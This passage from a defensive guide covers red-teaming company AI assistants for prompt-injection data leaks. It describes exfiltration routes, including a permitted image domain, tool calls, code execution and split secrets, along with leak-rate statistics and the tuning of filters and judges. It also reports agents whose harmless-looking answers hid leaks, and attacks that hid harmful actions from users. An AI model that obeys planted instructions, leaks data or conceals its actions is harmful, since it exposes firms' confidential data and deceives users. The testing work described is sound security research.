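Data can still leave through a permitted site. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI in which a planted instruction sent the contents of dozens of sensitive emails to an attacker. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosted Google Forms, which stored data that arrived in an image request. Testers should therefore check whether each permitted site can receive and store information from strangers, as well as whether the browser blocks other sites. They should also check for redirects, because a permitted site may forward requests elsewhere.

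NVIDIA's second fix is to show the user a link's full address before connecting to an external site, or to make links inactive so the user has to copy them. This reveals destinations that a harmless-looking label would hide, but it relies on a busy buyer reading a long address carefully. It also doesn't stop link previews. Willison (2024) notes that an application posting messages to Slack can switch previews off, and testers should confirm that they are off.

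The third fix is to remove links, formatting code and other active content from the model's output before displaying it. This protects users who would click without looking, but the software that removes the content may miss an unusual format. The fix also removes useful links, such as one from the assistant's answer to the contract it quotes. An application could restore these by adding its own links from the retrieval record, without using any address the model wrote.

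As a last resort, NVIDIA suggests disabling active content altogether. The purchasing assistant would then show only plain text. That may be acceptable for an assistant that reports delivery dates, but less so for one that displays charts or product photographs.

OpenAI takes another approach in ChatGPT, partly because strict site lists produce frequent warnings that people learn to ignore. Its software automatically loads an address only if a web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the assistant tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the software can show the user the information it would send and ask for confirmation. This is more useful than a general warning because the buyer can see that a contract price is about to be sent.

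Rehberger calls the approach a significant improvement but says that small leaks remain possible. The approach suits a public chatbot better than a company assistant, whose links often lead to internal documents that no public crawler has recorded. The company would need a separate rule for those links.

Testers can check the interface separately from the model. On the test copy, they add a harmless image to a response, hosted on a server they control, and see whether that server receives a request. Any request means that the route is open, even if it carries no data. They need to repeat the test in every version of the application, because one version may lack protections that another has. Rehberger found that OpenAI's early safeguards were missing from its macOS and iOS apps. The manufacturing firm hasn't tested its mobile app, so it can't assume that the browser's image restrictions also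 apply there.

### Connections made by tools and code

An assistant that can call tools may send data out without displaying anything unusual. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this at eBay with an agent built on a small open model. They gave the agent input that included sensitive data and asked it to summarise web pages containing planted instructions. In 423 of 480 runs, the agent sent a request to the attacker's server, and in 95% of those runs its final answer looked harmless. It sent no such requests in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

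The setup favoured the attacker, because the sensitive data was directly in the model's input and the system prompt was minimal. The 88% success rate is therefore weak evidence about a modern company assistant. But the mismatch between the answers and the network traffic would matter at any success rate. A red team that read only the answers would have missed nearly all of these leaks, so red teams also need to examine tool calls and outgoing connections.

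Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, data left in every run, and tags marking the web page as untrusted made no difference. An instruction to ignore commands in web content reduced the number of runs in which data left to 20, and adding the tags to that instruction reduced it to 17. A list of permitted domains blocked every request, although the agent still tried to send one in every run.

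The test of the domain list was easy because the attacker's server was clearly not on it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get around the list by using a compromised permitted site or a redirect. Their results for filters that inspected the outgoing data are harder to interpret. No data got out in those runs, but the agent also attempted far fewer requests. A filter that acts after an attempt shouldn't change how often the agent tries, so the difference may come from something else in the experiment.

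Checking requests one at a time can also miss a leak. When the planted instructions made the agent divide a secret between several requests, recognisable sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of runs, down from 97%, though the attack also failed more often. Testers should search all the requests from a session together, and tell the developers if the live filter examines each one separately.

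Code execution creates a broader route for data to leave. Some assistants write and run short programs to draw charts or analyse data, and these programs can open network connections. The application can inspect the command that starts a program, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that the application cannot monitor what happens once another process is running. NVIDIA therefore recommends operating system and network restrictions that apply to every process, however it started.

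NVIDIA advises blocking outgoing connections by default and permitting only the destinations a task needs. It also recommends limiting which servers can look up internet addresses, because a lookup can carry data out. If a person can approve exceptions, each connection should need fresh approval, since one legitimate approval might otherwise cover a later attack. The drawback is extra work for administrators and users.

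Testers can check the restriction on outbound connections by running a harmless program, in the same environment as the model's code, that tries to connect to their own server. As with direct tests of tool permissions, they don't need to persuade the model to do anything. They should also confirm that the assistant can't edit the list of permitted destinations.

Restricting an agent's network access doesn't guarantee that its responses are free of protected data. In its July 2026 report, NVIDIA's red team described agents whose outgoing connections were blocked. The block worked and made attacks slower and less reliable, but the testers could often still get credentials by asking for them over several turns of ordinary chat, because the agents still had access to them.

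The purchasing assistant, by contrast, has to send messages to suppliers, so their addresses will be on the list of permitted recipients. The list therefore can't stop the assistant from sending one supplier's prices to another. The code that sends messages also needs to check which records the assistant used and whether the recipient may see them. Lan and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of text through to each tool call, but they didn't test a system that does this. On the copy, the red team can put a marker price in one invented supplier's contract and ask the assistant to write to a second invented supplier about it. The code should block the message even though the second supplier's address is permitted.

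## Counting successes and failures

A red team's log may contain several thousand attempts, a few of which leaked data. Testers usually summarise such a log with the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Counting attempts can give a very different rate from counting tasks, even for the same log.

### One log, several rates

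Suppose the manufacturing firm's testers try to extract 20 marker records through the assistant, with 50 attempts at each. They divide the work into five campaigns of four records. Of the 1,000 attempts, 12 leak a marker, exposing four different records across three campaigns. The attack success rate is therefore 1.2% by attempt, 20% by record and 60% by campaign.

The first figure is the chance that a single try works, the second is the share of the data that a persistent attacker could get, and the third is how often a whole campaign gets any data. A speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, described a month-long test of 50 agents with more than two million attempted chats. The attackers broke every agent, so the success rate per agent was 100%, but that figure doesn't show what share of the chats succeeded.

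An attack's success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two ways to make a model comply with harmful requests. One method succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%. But the first method got 392 responses to each request, and a program picked the most promising, while the second got only one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

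Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each, and 88% for its best attack method. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but resending plain requests seems to have achieved most of what the best attack method did.

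*AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, reports how success varies with the number of attempts allowed. A firm can do the same if its log records the attempt on which each marker first leaked.

The choice of goals also affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke the provider's policy. A leak test has the same fault if it includes documents that the test account is allowed to read. In the invented log, if ten markers from the assistant's guidance on tone were added and all of them leaked, the rate by record would rise from 20% to 47% without any more confidential data being at risk.

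A stricter definition of success lowers the measured success rate. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* describes a contest in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times in more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 3%. Including harmful actions that the agent didn't hide could only have raised that figure.

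### The model's rate and the deployment's

Developers usually publish attack success rates for a model, but a firm needs to know about its whole deployment. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 sessions from coding and personal assistants and replayed each one on the new model from the point where the planted text appeared. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the attacker's goal. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because Gray Swan had trained its attacking program against Claude models.

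A replay of this kind starts with the planted text already in the model's input, so it can't measure how often a firm's own filter would have removed the text. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that the model's contribution is hard to isolate in a working agent because the agent takes a series of steps that can vary from run to run, and because faults in ordinary software get mixed up with faults in the model.

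Suppose the testers send the purchasing department 200 emails with planted instructions. The prompt filter removes 150, and the search retrieves 40 of the other 50. The model follows the instructions in 8 of those 40, and the code that sends messages blocks 7 of the 8. The model's failure rate is 8 in 40, or 20%, while the deployment's is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The model's rate helps the firm choose between models. The deployment's rate is a better guide to how safe the firm's prices are, but only while the other safeguards stay the same. If a developer removed the check on outgoing messages, the deployment's rate would rise to 4%.

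A deployment can also leak data when the model works correctly, for example if the search wrongly returns a payroll sheet and the model uses it to answer a trainee. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore want testers to evaluate privacy across the whole application and specify where the leaked data was, such as in the document store, the logs or the model's training data.

### What a clean result allows

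Suppose 250 attempts produce no leaks. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of causing a leak, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 250 clean attempts is (1 − *p*)^250. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^250 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

The clean result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts approximates this upper limit, so the testers would need about 3,000 clean attempts to bring it down to 0.1%.

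Even a low rate gives an attacker good odds over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

If a firm's true leak rate were at the 1.2% limit, it would have a 95% chance of at least one leak in the next 250 attempts, even though its test found none.

### Why adaptive attempts don't fit the formula

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. Testers can come close to this by choosing their inputs beforehand and starting a new session for each attempt. An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, because it uses each failure to improve the next one. In the nine-configuration study by Deep and colleagues, one defence had a much higher leak rate in the long test than in the first 25 rounds, so a limit calculated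 from the early rounds would have been too low for the later ones. The study's scorer also missed reworded secrets.

A large set of attempts may also contain little variety. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successes may be one attack repeated. Failures can repeat in the same way. If 250 attempts are rewordings of ten ideas, they provide little evidence about an eleventh, and the formula underestimates the uncertainty.

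An average can also hide differences between attacks. If 100 planted emails have an average success rate of 1%, each may work 1% of the time, in which case an attacker who sends any one of them 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Alternatively, one email may always work while the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one at random then has a 1% chance of success, however often they send it, but anyone who finds the right email succeeds every time. The firm can tell which situation it is in by running each email several times.

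For adaptive tests, it makes more sense to treat each campaign as one trial, provided each starts afresh. Deep and colleagues describe three clean campaigns against their output filter, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per campaign. Twenty clean campaigns would lower that limit to about 14%, but few firms can afford to run that many long campaigns. This method is also harsh because it ignores how long the filter held out in each campaign. The figures for single attempts are still a useful guide to how much testing a firm has done, but they don't set an upper limit on a persistent attacker's success rate.

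### Verifying a leak

All these rates depend on a person or program correctly deciding whether data leaked. Searching the output for a marker record is the easiest method, and its most common error is missing a paraphrase or translation.

A marker search can also raise a false alarm if the marker is a word in the attacker's instruction and not part of the protected data. In *第二週回顧* ("Second-week review"), Eric (2026), a security blogger in Taiwan, reports testing ten kinds of attack on a document summariser. One response contained the attack's marker word only because the model quoted it while refusing. Testers can avoid this by putting the marker only in the protected record, so that a refusal that quotes it is a real leak.

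Logs of retrievals and tool calls are more trustworthy than the assistant's own account, and testers also need them to find leaks that never appear in an answer. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* relied on server logs because assistants had misreported their own behaviour in two earlier tests. The most common mistake with a log is to count an attempt as a completed leak. A logged call to send an email may have failed, or a later check may have blocked it, so testers should also check whether the email reached the receiving account. Testers can also miss a completed leak if its log entries are missing.

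A judging model can recognise paraphrases, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one example, attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge records more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second. A firm that changes its model could see the same effect and believe that its assistant had become safer.

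The judge's errors distort the measured leak rate more when leaks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a real leak, and the judge detects 90% of leaks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. It will flag 9 real leaks and about 50 harmless answers, so the measured rate will be nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. A person should therefore read every flagged answer before it counts as a leak, along with a sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many leaks the judge missed.

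Human reviewers also make mistakes. After hundreds of answers, a reviewer may miss a discount written in words rather than digits, or record a leak without checking whether the reader was allowed to see the data. Two people can review the same sample separately to measure how often they disagree.

### False wins at a bank

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found false successes in their own automated red teaming. They trained a model to attack the guardrails (input and output checks) of a financial-services application. In each round, the model made 12 attempts at each of four goals. Training rewarded the attempts that a judge, often another language model, scored highest, so any error by the judge could teach the attacking model to produce more false successes.

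When the researchers checked early results by hand, they found that the scores overstated the number of real bypasses. An apparent success could mean that a guardrail was unavailable, a broken check had let everything through, or the judge had scored a refusal as a success. The researchers now give no credit for empty responses or unreadable scores, and they leave these cases out of training.

In some tests, the attacker had to get a specified piece of personal data, such as a phone number, past a detector. If the attacker left the number out or changed a digit, the detector might find nothing, and the attempt would falsely look like a success. The researchers compared several ways to check that the right data was present. They used 800 queries about generated attacks to test two models. In 3.5% of cases, the general-purpose model Opus 4.8 overlooked data that was present, and in 3.0% it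 reported data that was absent. The corresponding error rates for TypeSafe Jev, a model specialised for such decisions, were 3.0% and 2.5%. A program that read the text as an image and searched for a match overlooked 19% of the data that was present.

The judge could also count an attack as successful when the response did something undesirable other than the attack's goal. Liu and colleagues found 274 attacks counted as successes where Opus's explanation suggested this had happened. One researcher compared each response with the goal and its success criterion and found that none had met the goal. Jev, given the same cases, rejected 223 (81%) and accepted the other 51.

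The researchers selected the 274 cases because they looked suspicious, so these figures don't show that Opus is usually wrong or how common such errors are among all successes. The researchers also studied only one financial-services setting and didn't test whether a different judge would have trained a better attacker. Jev isn't clearly the better judge either. On the wider set of recorded responses, it detected only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had recorded, and nobody has established which model was right about the rest.

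Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time after training on Opus's decisions, up from 52.7%. This agreement rate measures how well Laya learned to imitate Opus, perhaps including its mistakes. A firm choosing a judge should test it on cases people have checked.

A response that misses the attacker's goal may still leak data. Liu and colleagues give an invented example in which a request for a cake recipe produces somebody's email address and phone number. Because the attack failed, the testers should not count the leak toward that attack's success rate, but they should record it as a separate finding.

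### Changing one thing at a time

Once the testers can count leaks reliably, they'll want to know what causes them. Two tests often differ in model, task and attacker at once, which makes it unclear why their leak rates differ. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable. With the purchasing assistant, the testers could move a planted instruction from the body of an email to an attachment and keep everything else the same. If the leak rate rose by more than chance would explain, the move to the attachment would be the likely cause.

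In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li applied the same principle to the number of rounds, keeping 21 scenarios, the attackers, the defending models and the scoring the same. The benchmark's attackers are designed to change their approach over several rounds, but when the researchers counted only the first turn, 0–1% of attacks succeeded. A firm that tested those scenarios with single messages would have found almost no successful attacks.

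Eric had tested his ten attacks separately in earlier posts, with varying model settings, tasks and definitions of success. He therefore repeated them all with the same summariser and data, running each five times. An attack spread over three turns, which he had expected to do best, never succeeded. An attack framed as a hypothetical exposed data in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to rank the attacks firmly, because three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

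Testers who change one thing at a time can miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. A new filter and a new model might each work well alone but fail together, perhaps because the filter changes text in a way the model handles badly. Testers should therefore try the final combination of settings before relying on it. Adaptive attacks make conditions harder to compare, because the attacker will send different inputs under each one. Testers can at least keep the attacking program, starting information and number of attempts allowed the same.

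### A finding report

The example below is a report on an invented finding about the purchasing assistant. The testers saw the leak in one of 20 exploratory runs. They then ran the same test 200 more times and calculated the leak rate from only the new runs, because they had chosen this input after seeing it cause a leak in the exploratory runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An instruction planted in one supplier's email made the assistant send that supplier another supplier's price |
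| Data exposed | A marker discount from an invented contract |
| Safeguard that failed | The sending code checked the recipient's address but not which contract the message drew on |
| Attempts | 200, after 20 exploratory runs that the rate excludes |
| Repeats | The same email every time, in a new session with the same settings |
| Verified leaks | 6 messages reached the outside test account. A search found the exact marker in 5, and a person found a paraphrase in the other. The log shows 3 more attempts to send the discount, which failed and don't count |
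| Rate and interval | 3.0% of attempts; 95% confidence interval 1.1% to 6.4% |
| Severity | High: a supplier could learn a rival's prices, and nobody can recall the message |
| Conditions | Test copy; a buyer's account; prompt filter on at its live setting; no human approval before sending; model, prompt and filter versions recorded in the log |
| Suggested fix | Block any message that draws on a contract the recipient may not see. Owner: the application team |
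| Not tested | Other wordings; an adaptive attacker; languages other than English; scanned attachments; the mobile app |

The severity rating reflects both the harm from one leak and the chance to repeat the attempt. At 3% per attempt, a supplier who got the assistant to process 50 such emails would have about a 78% chance of obtaining the price. That chance would be about 43% at the low end of the confidence interval and 96% at the high end. Any of these values would give the firm good reason to fix the sending code, so running another thousand tests first would only delay the repair.

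## Choosing and tuning safeguards after a test

The suggested fix for the finding about the supplier's email was to block any message that draws on a contract the recipient isn't allowed to see. The application team should still compare that fix with the alternatives. Both Microsoft and AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* list permissions, filters and human review among the safeguards for an AI application, but neither ranks them for responding to a finding. A sensible order is to consider removing the data first, then narrowing access to it, blocking the leak in code, or having a person approve the action. A filter or an instruction to the model comes last because it only makes the leak less likely.

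### From a finding to a fix

Data that the assistant can't reach can't leak through it, so removal is the most reliable fix. It also has few drawbacks when nobody needs the data. The firm could take ten years of expired contracts out of the search index in an afternoon, and buyers would lose only the ability to ask what a pump cost in 2019. But the price in the finding came from a current contract. If the firm removed current contracts too, buyers would have to look up every price themselves, and the assistant would lose much of its purpose.

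The firm could instead restrict the assistant to a supplier's own contracts while it handles that supplier's email, so an instruction planted in the email couldn't make it reveal a rival's price. This wouldn't slow down the answers. But a buyer who wanted to compare two quotes would need a separate session, and somebody would first have to label every contract with its supplier. Labeling could take weeks if many of the contracts are scans, whereas correcting the permissions on a single folder takes minutes.

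The suggested fix is a deterministic check in the sending code, based on a record of the contracts in the model's input. It would add almost no delay, though developers might need two weeks to build it. It would also block some legitimate messages. If a buyer compares two quotes and then asks the assistant to write to one of the suppliers, the check would block the message even if it contained nothing confidential, because the rival's contract was in the input.

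Broader controls can interfere much more with ordinary tasks. In *AutoPI*, researchers replayed successful attacks against three published defences that place controls around a model instead of retraining it. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks succeeded again, but the defences reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks didn't adapt to the defences, so the true success rates could be higher. A narrow rule for one finding should interfere less, but someone still has to maintain it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates tools so they can't do damage, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

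Human approval needs less development but more daily work. If buyers send 200 messages a day through the assistant and spend 30 seconds checking each, the checks add 100 minutes of work a day, and messages are delayed whenever a buyer is away from their desk.

People also stop reading carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. In a more direct test, described in a blog post by Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the classifier its default at the time. A coding command is also harder to judge than a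 letter to a supplier, but buyers would probably still tire in the same way.

Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions. AWS recommends human review for high-risk outputs. The purchasing assistant could therefore ask for approval only when the sending code would otherwise block a message, and show the buyer the recipient and the contracts involved. Buyers could then send legitimate messages that the code would have blocked. A careless buyer could still approve a leak, so the firm might keep an absolute block for the most sensitive contracts.

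Adding an instruction to the system prompt or tightening a filter setting may take only an hour, so it's a reasonable choice on the day a test finds a leak, while developers build a check in code. It may also be enough when the data matters little, or when no rule in code can describe the leak, as with an answer that hints at a planned redundancy without naming anyone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the practical goal of security is to make an attack cost well over what the attacker would gain. A filter that takes a few hundred attempts to bypass might be enough to protect the assistant's guidance on tone, but not a rival's price on a million-pound contract. They also note that one weakness may need several fixes, so the firm can keep the stricter filter after adding the code check, provided the filter doesn't block too much legitimate work.

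### Setting the threshold

A classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold. Suppose a company's assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 are attacks. The company can choose a sensitive setting or a selective one, which requires stronger evidence to block a request.

| Setting | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Attacks stopped per day | Legitimate requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are attacks |
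|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Selective | 70% | 0.1% | 14 | About 100 | 12% |

Most blocks are mistakes at either setting because attacks are so rare. The last column, known as precision, depends on the share of requests that are attacks, or base rate:

precision = (base rate × share of attacks caught) / (base rate × share of attacks caught + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

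The sensitive setting stops four more attacks a day and blocks about 900 more legitimate requests, or 225 for each extra attack stopped. It is worth using if:

chance that an attack past the filter leaks data × harm of a leak > 225 × cost of blocking a legitimate request

If each wrongly blocked request wastes £2 of staff time, the right-hand side is £450. Suppose half of the attacks that pass the filter also get past the later safeguards and cause a leak. The sensitive setting is then worthwhile if the average leak costs more than £900, and leaking a supplier's price could easily cost more than that. If a check in the sending code lets only one in 1,000 of those attacks cause a leak, the average leak would have to cost more than £450,000. A good check behind the filter can therefore justify a selective setting, which wrongly blocks fewer requests.

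The company needs to measure how well the later safeguards work on attacks that have already passed the filter, because those attacks may be harder for them to stop. The calculation also treats each attack as a single attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of detection, a persistent attacker would need an average of ten attempts to get past the sensitive setting and between three and four to get past the selective one, so neither setting would stop the attacker for long without another safeguard.

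Few companies know how many attacks they receive. With two attacks a day instead of 20, the sensitive setting would block about 2,250 legitimate requests for each extra attack it stopped. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against deceptive interactions, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. If all 20 attacks require the assistant to send a message outside the company, and only 2,000 of the daily requests involve such messages, the company could run the sensitive filter on those requests alone. With the same error rates, it would still stop 18 attacks but block only about 20 legitimate requests.

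Published tests often understate how many false alerts a detector will raise for each true one, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic would. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also tested a detector that scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above normal sessions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Their detectors review finished sessions, so a false alert wastes an analyst's time but doesn't interrupt the user.

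### How much legitimate work filters block

A filter's false positive rate depends heavily on the harmless text used to measure it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports low rates for three filters on 1,805 harmless chat prompts, some chosen to provoke wrong refusals. Llama Guard blocked 33 prompts (1.83%), while the other two blocked one and three. Those two used more permissive rules, so their lower rates don't show that they are better filters.

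Some filters wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when those prompts contain words typical of prompt injections. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one such word and 10.62% of those containing three. Another filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none.

Questions about security are harder still. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that were correct. It still blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public sources. They tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. They chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so the false positive rate should be much lower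 for ordinary buyers, though it might be closer to a third for the firm's own security staff.

An assistant also filters the results that its tools return, which can look very different from chat. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on harmless tool results from two agent benchmarks, and false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the tool results in one benchmark. Those flags would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a task uses several results and one wrong flag stops it.

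Larger models used as judges can have the same problem. In *SkillHarm* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4–12% of successful attacks but blocked 40–42% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked only 14–26% of those runs but missed 36–44% of the successful attacks.

The best detector in Liu's test flagged less than 1% of harmless results on both agent benchmarks, so high false-alarm rates aren't inevitable. The firm can test a filter in its own assistant by running it, without blocking anything, on a week of ordinary questions, supplier emails and order-system results. The firm should count the tasks the filter would have stopped as well as the individual flags.

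Lowering the threshold catches only attacks that the filter already scores as somewhat suspicious. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that detectors can give real attacks very low scores when they differ from the attacks in training, and that some of these attacks succeed against live models. If an attack scores lower than most suppliers' emails, no usable threshold will catch it, so the firm will need a different filter or a fix higher in the order.

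### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

Developers can also retrain a model or filter on the attacks that a red team finds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found a case where more attacks did not produce a better defence. The study used two automated attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

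The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. They then tried three new attacks on each copy, using 40 tasks from another benchmark, and recorded how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The number was 19 for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 11 for the other copy.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy correct examples. The table shows the worst result for each version, including versions trained on attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

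| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models and produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, and on Llama the collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671). Even the gap between 19 and 11 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +41 percentage points if the two results are treated as independent samples. A task-by-task comparison would be more suitable, because both versions faced the same 40 tasks.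 The researchers also chose tasks that simple attacks could already break on the unprotected Qwen model, so the figures don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail.

He and colleagues think the attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept repeating a few techniques. Both programs encourage variety, but new wording can be enough to count as variety. An attack can change nearly every word and still rely on the same trick, such as telling the model that the user's task is already finished. The researchers used language models to sort the attacks by technique and to score how well each collection covered the techniques in a set of new attacks. The scores for RL-Hammer and PISmith soon stopped improving.

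Nobody has checked those scores against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that repetition is the only cause. The largest collection of all, PIPETTE's 8,299 attacks for Qwen, gave the best defence, so size alone doesn't seem to do harm.

PIPETTE gives its attack program an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that the collection doesn't yet cover. It then trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest retrieved text contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores individual pieces of the agent's output during training, which helps the agent learn to ignore the attack without abandoning the task.

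The full system reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.29% to 0.48%. The retrained model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before retraining. Against adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task, the highest attack success rates on three other models were 2.5% to 10%, down from 17.5% to 92.5% without PIPETTE. These attackers used a small model and had no specific instructions for beating PIPETTE, so a better-equipped attacker would probably do better.

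A firm that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can group its own findings by technique before tuning a filter. If 40 of its 50 successful attacks use the same technique with different wording, the firm should add more examples of the other techniques rather than more of that one.

### Rounds of testing and repair

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "break-fix cycles", in which a red team attacks a system, developers repair it, and the team attacks the repaired version. Microsoft used several rounds on its Phi-3 models. One round isn't enough because a repair can introduce new risks. In another study, He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, and they acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model.

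A repaired safeguard can fail by blocking too much harmless content. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested agents that read web pages from screenshots, using pages with malicious pop-ups. Retraining a detector on the attack pages cut the share of successful attacks from 87.0% to zero for one agent and from 91.5% to zero for another. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the first agent and to 38.9% for the second. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general as well as attacks.

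Retraining the main model can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. After He and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. They suggest that such training can teach a model to stop whenever retrieved text sounds like an instruction.

Fixing one attack route may also make another less safe. *AutoPI* cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. The purchasing assistant receives pasted text as well as tool results, since buyers sometimes paste a supplier's email into the chat.

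Each round for the purchasing assistant should therefore begin by repeating the original attack to check that the repair works. The testers then run a fixed set of ordinary tasks, including some that the new rule might wrongly block, such as writing to a supplier after comparing two quotes. After that, they try new attacks on the repaired system, including through related routes. If the sending code now blocks the message, for example, they might check whether the same price can be sent in an attachment or a calendar invitation.

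Developers should make one change at a time where they can, although an urgent leak may justify several at once. The firm can stop when a new round of testing produces only failures it has agreed to accept, or when another repair would cost more than the leak it would prevent.

### Attacks held back from tuning

If developers adjust a filter until it blocks every attack they have, a perfect score shows only that it blocks those attacks. Testers should therefore hide some attacks from everyone who tunes the safeguards, and use those attacks only to check the result.

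A detector's test score can be misleading if its training data includes examples from the same benchmark. Liu found that PIGuard, with its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark but only 2.1% in another. Its training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar failure with detectors that examine an agent's tool calls. One type of detector scored 0.996 out of 1 when they trained and tested it on the same benchmark, but none of the detectors did better than chance on that benchmark after training on a different one.

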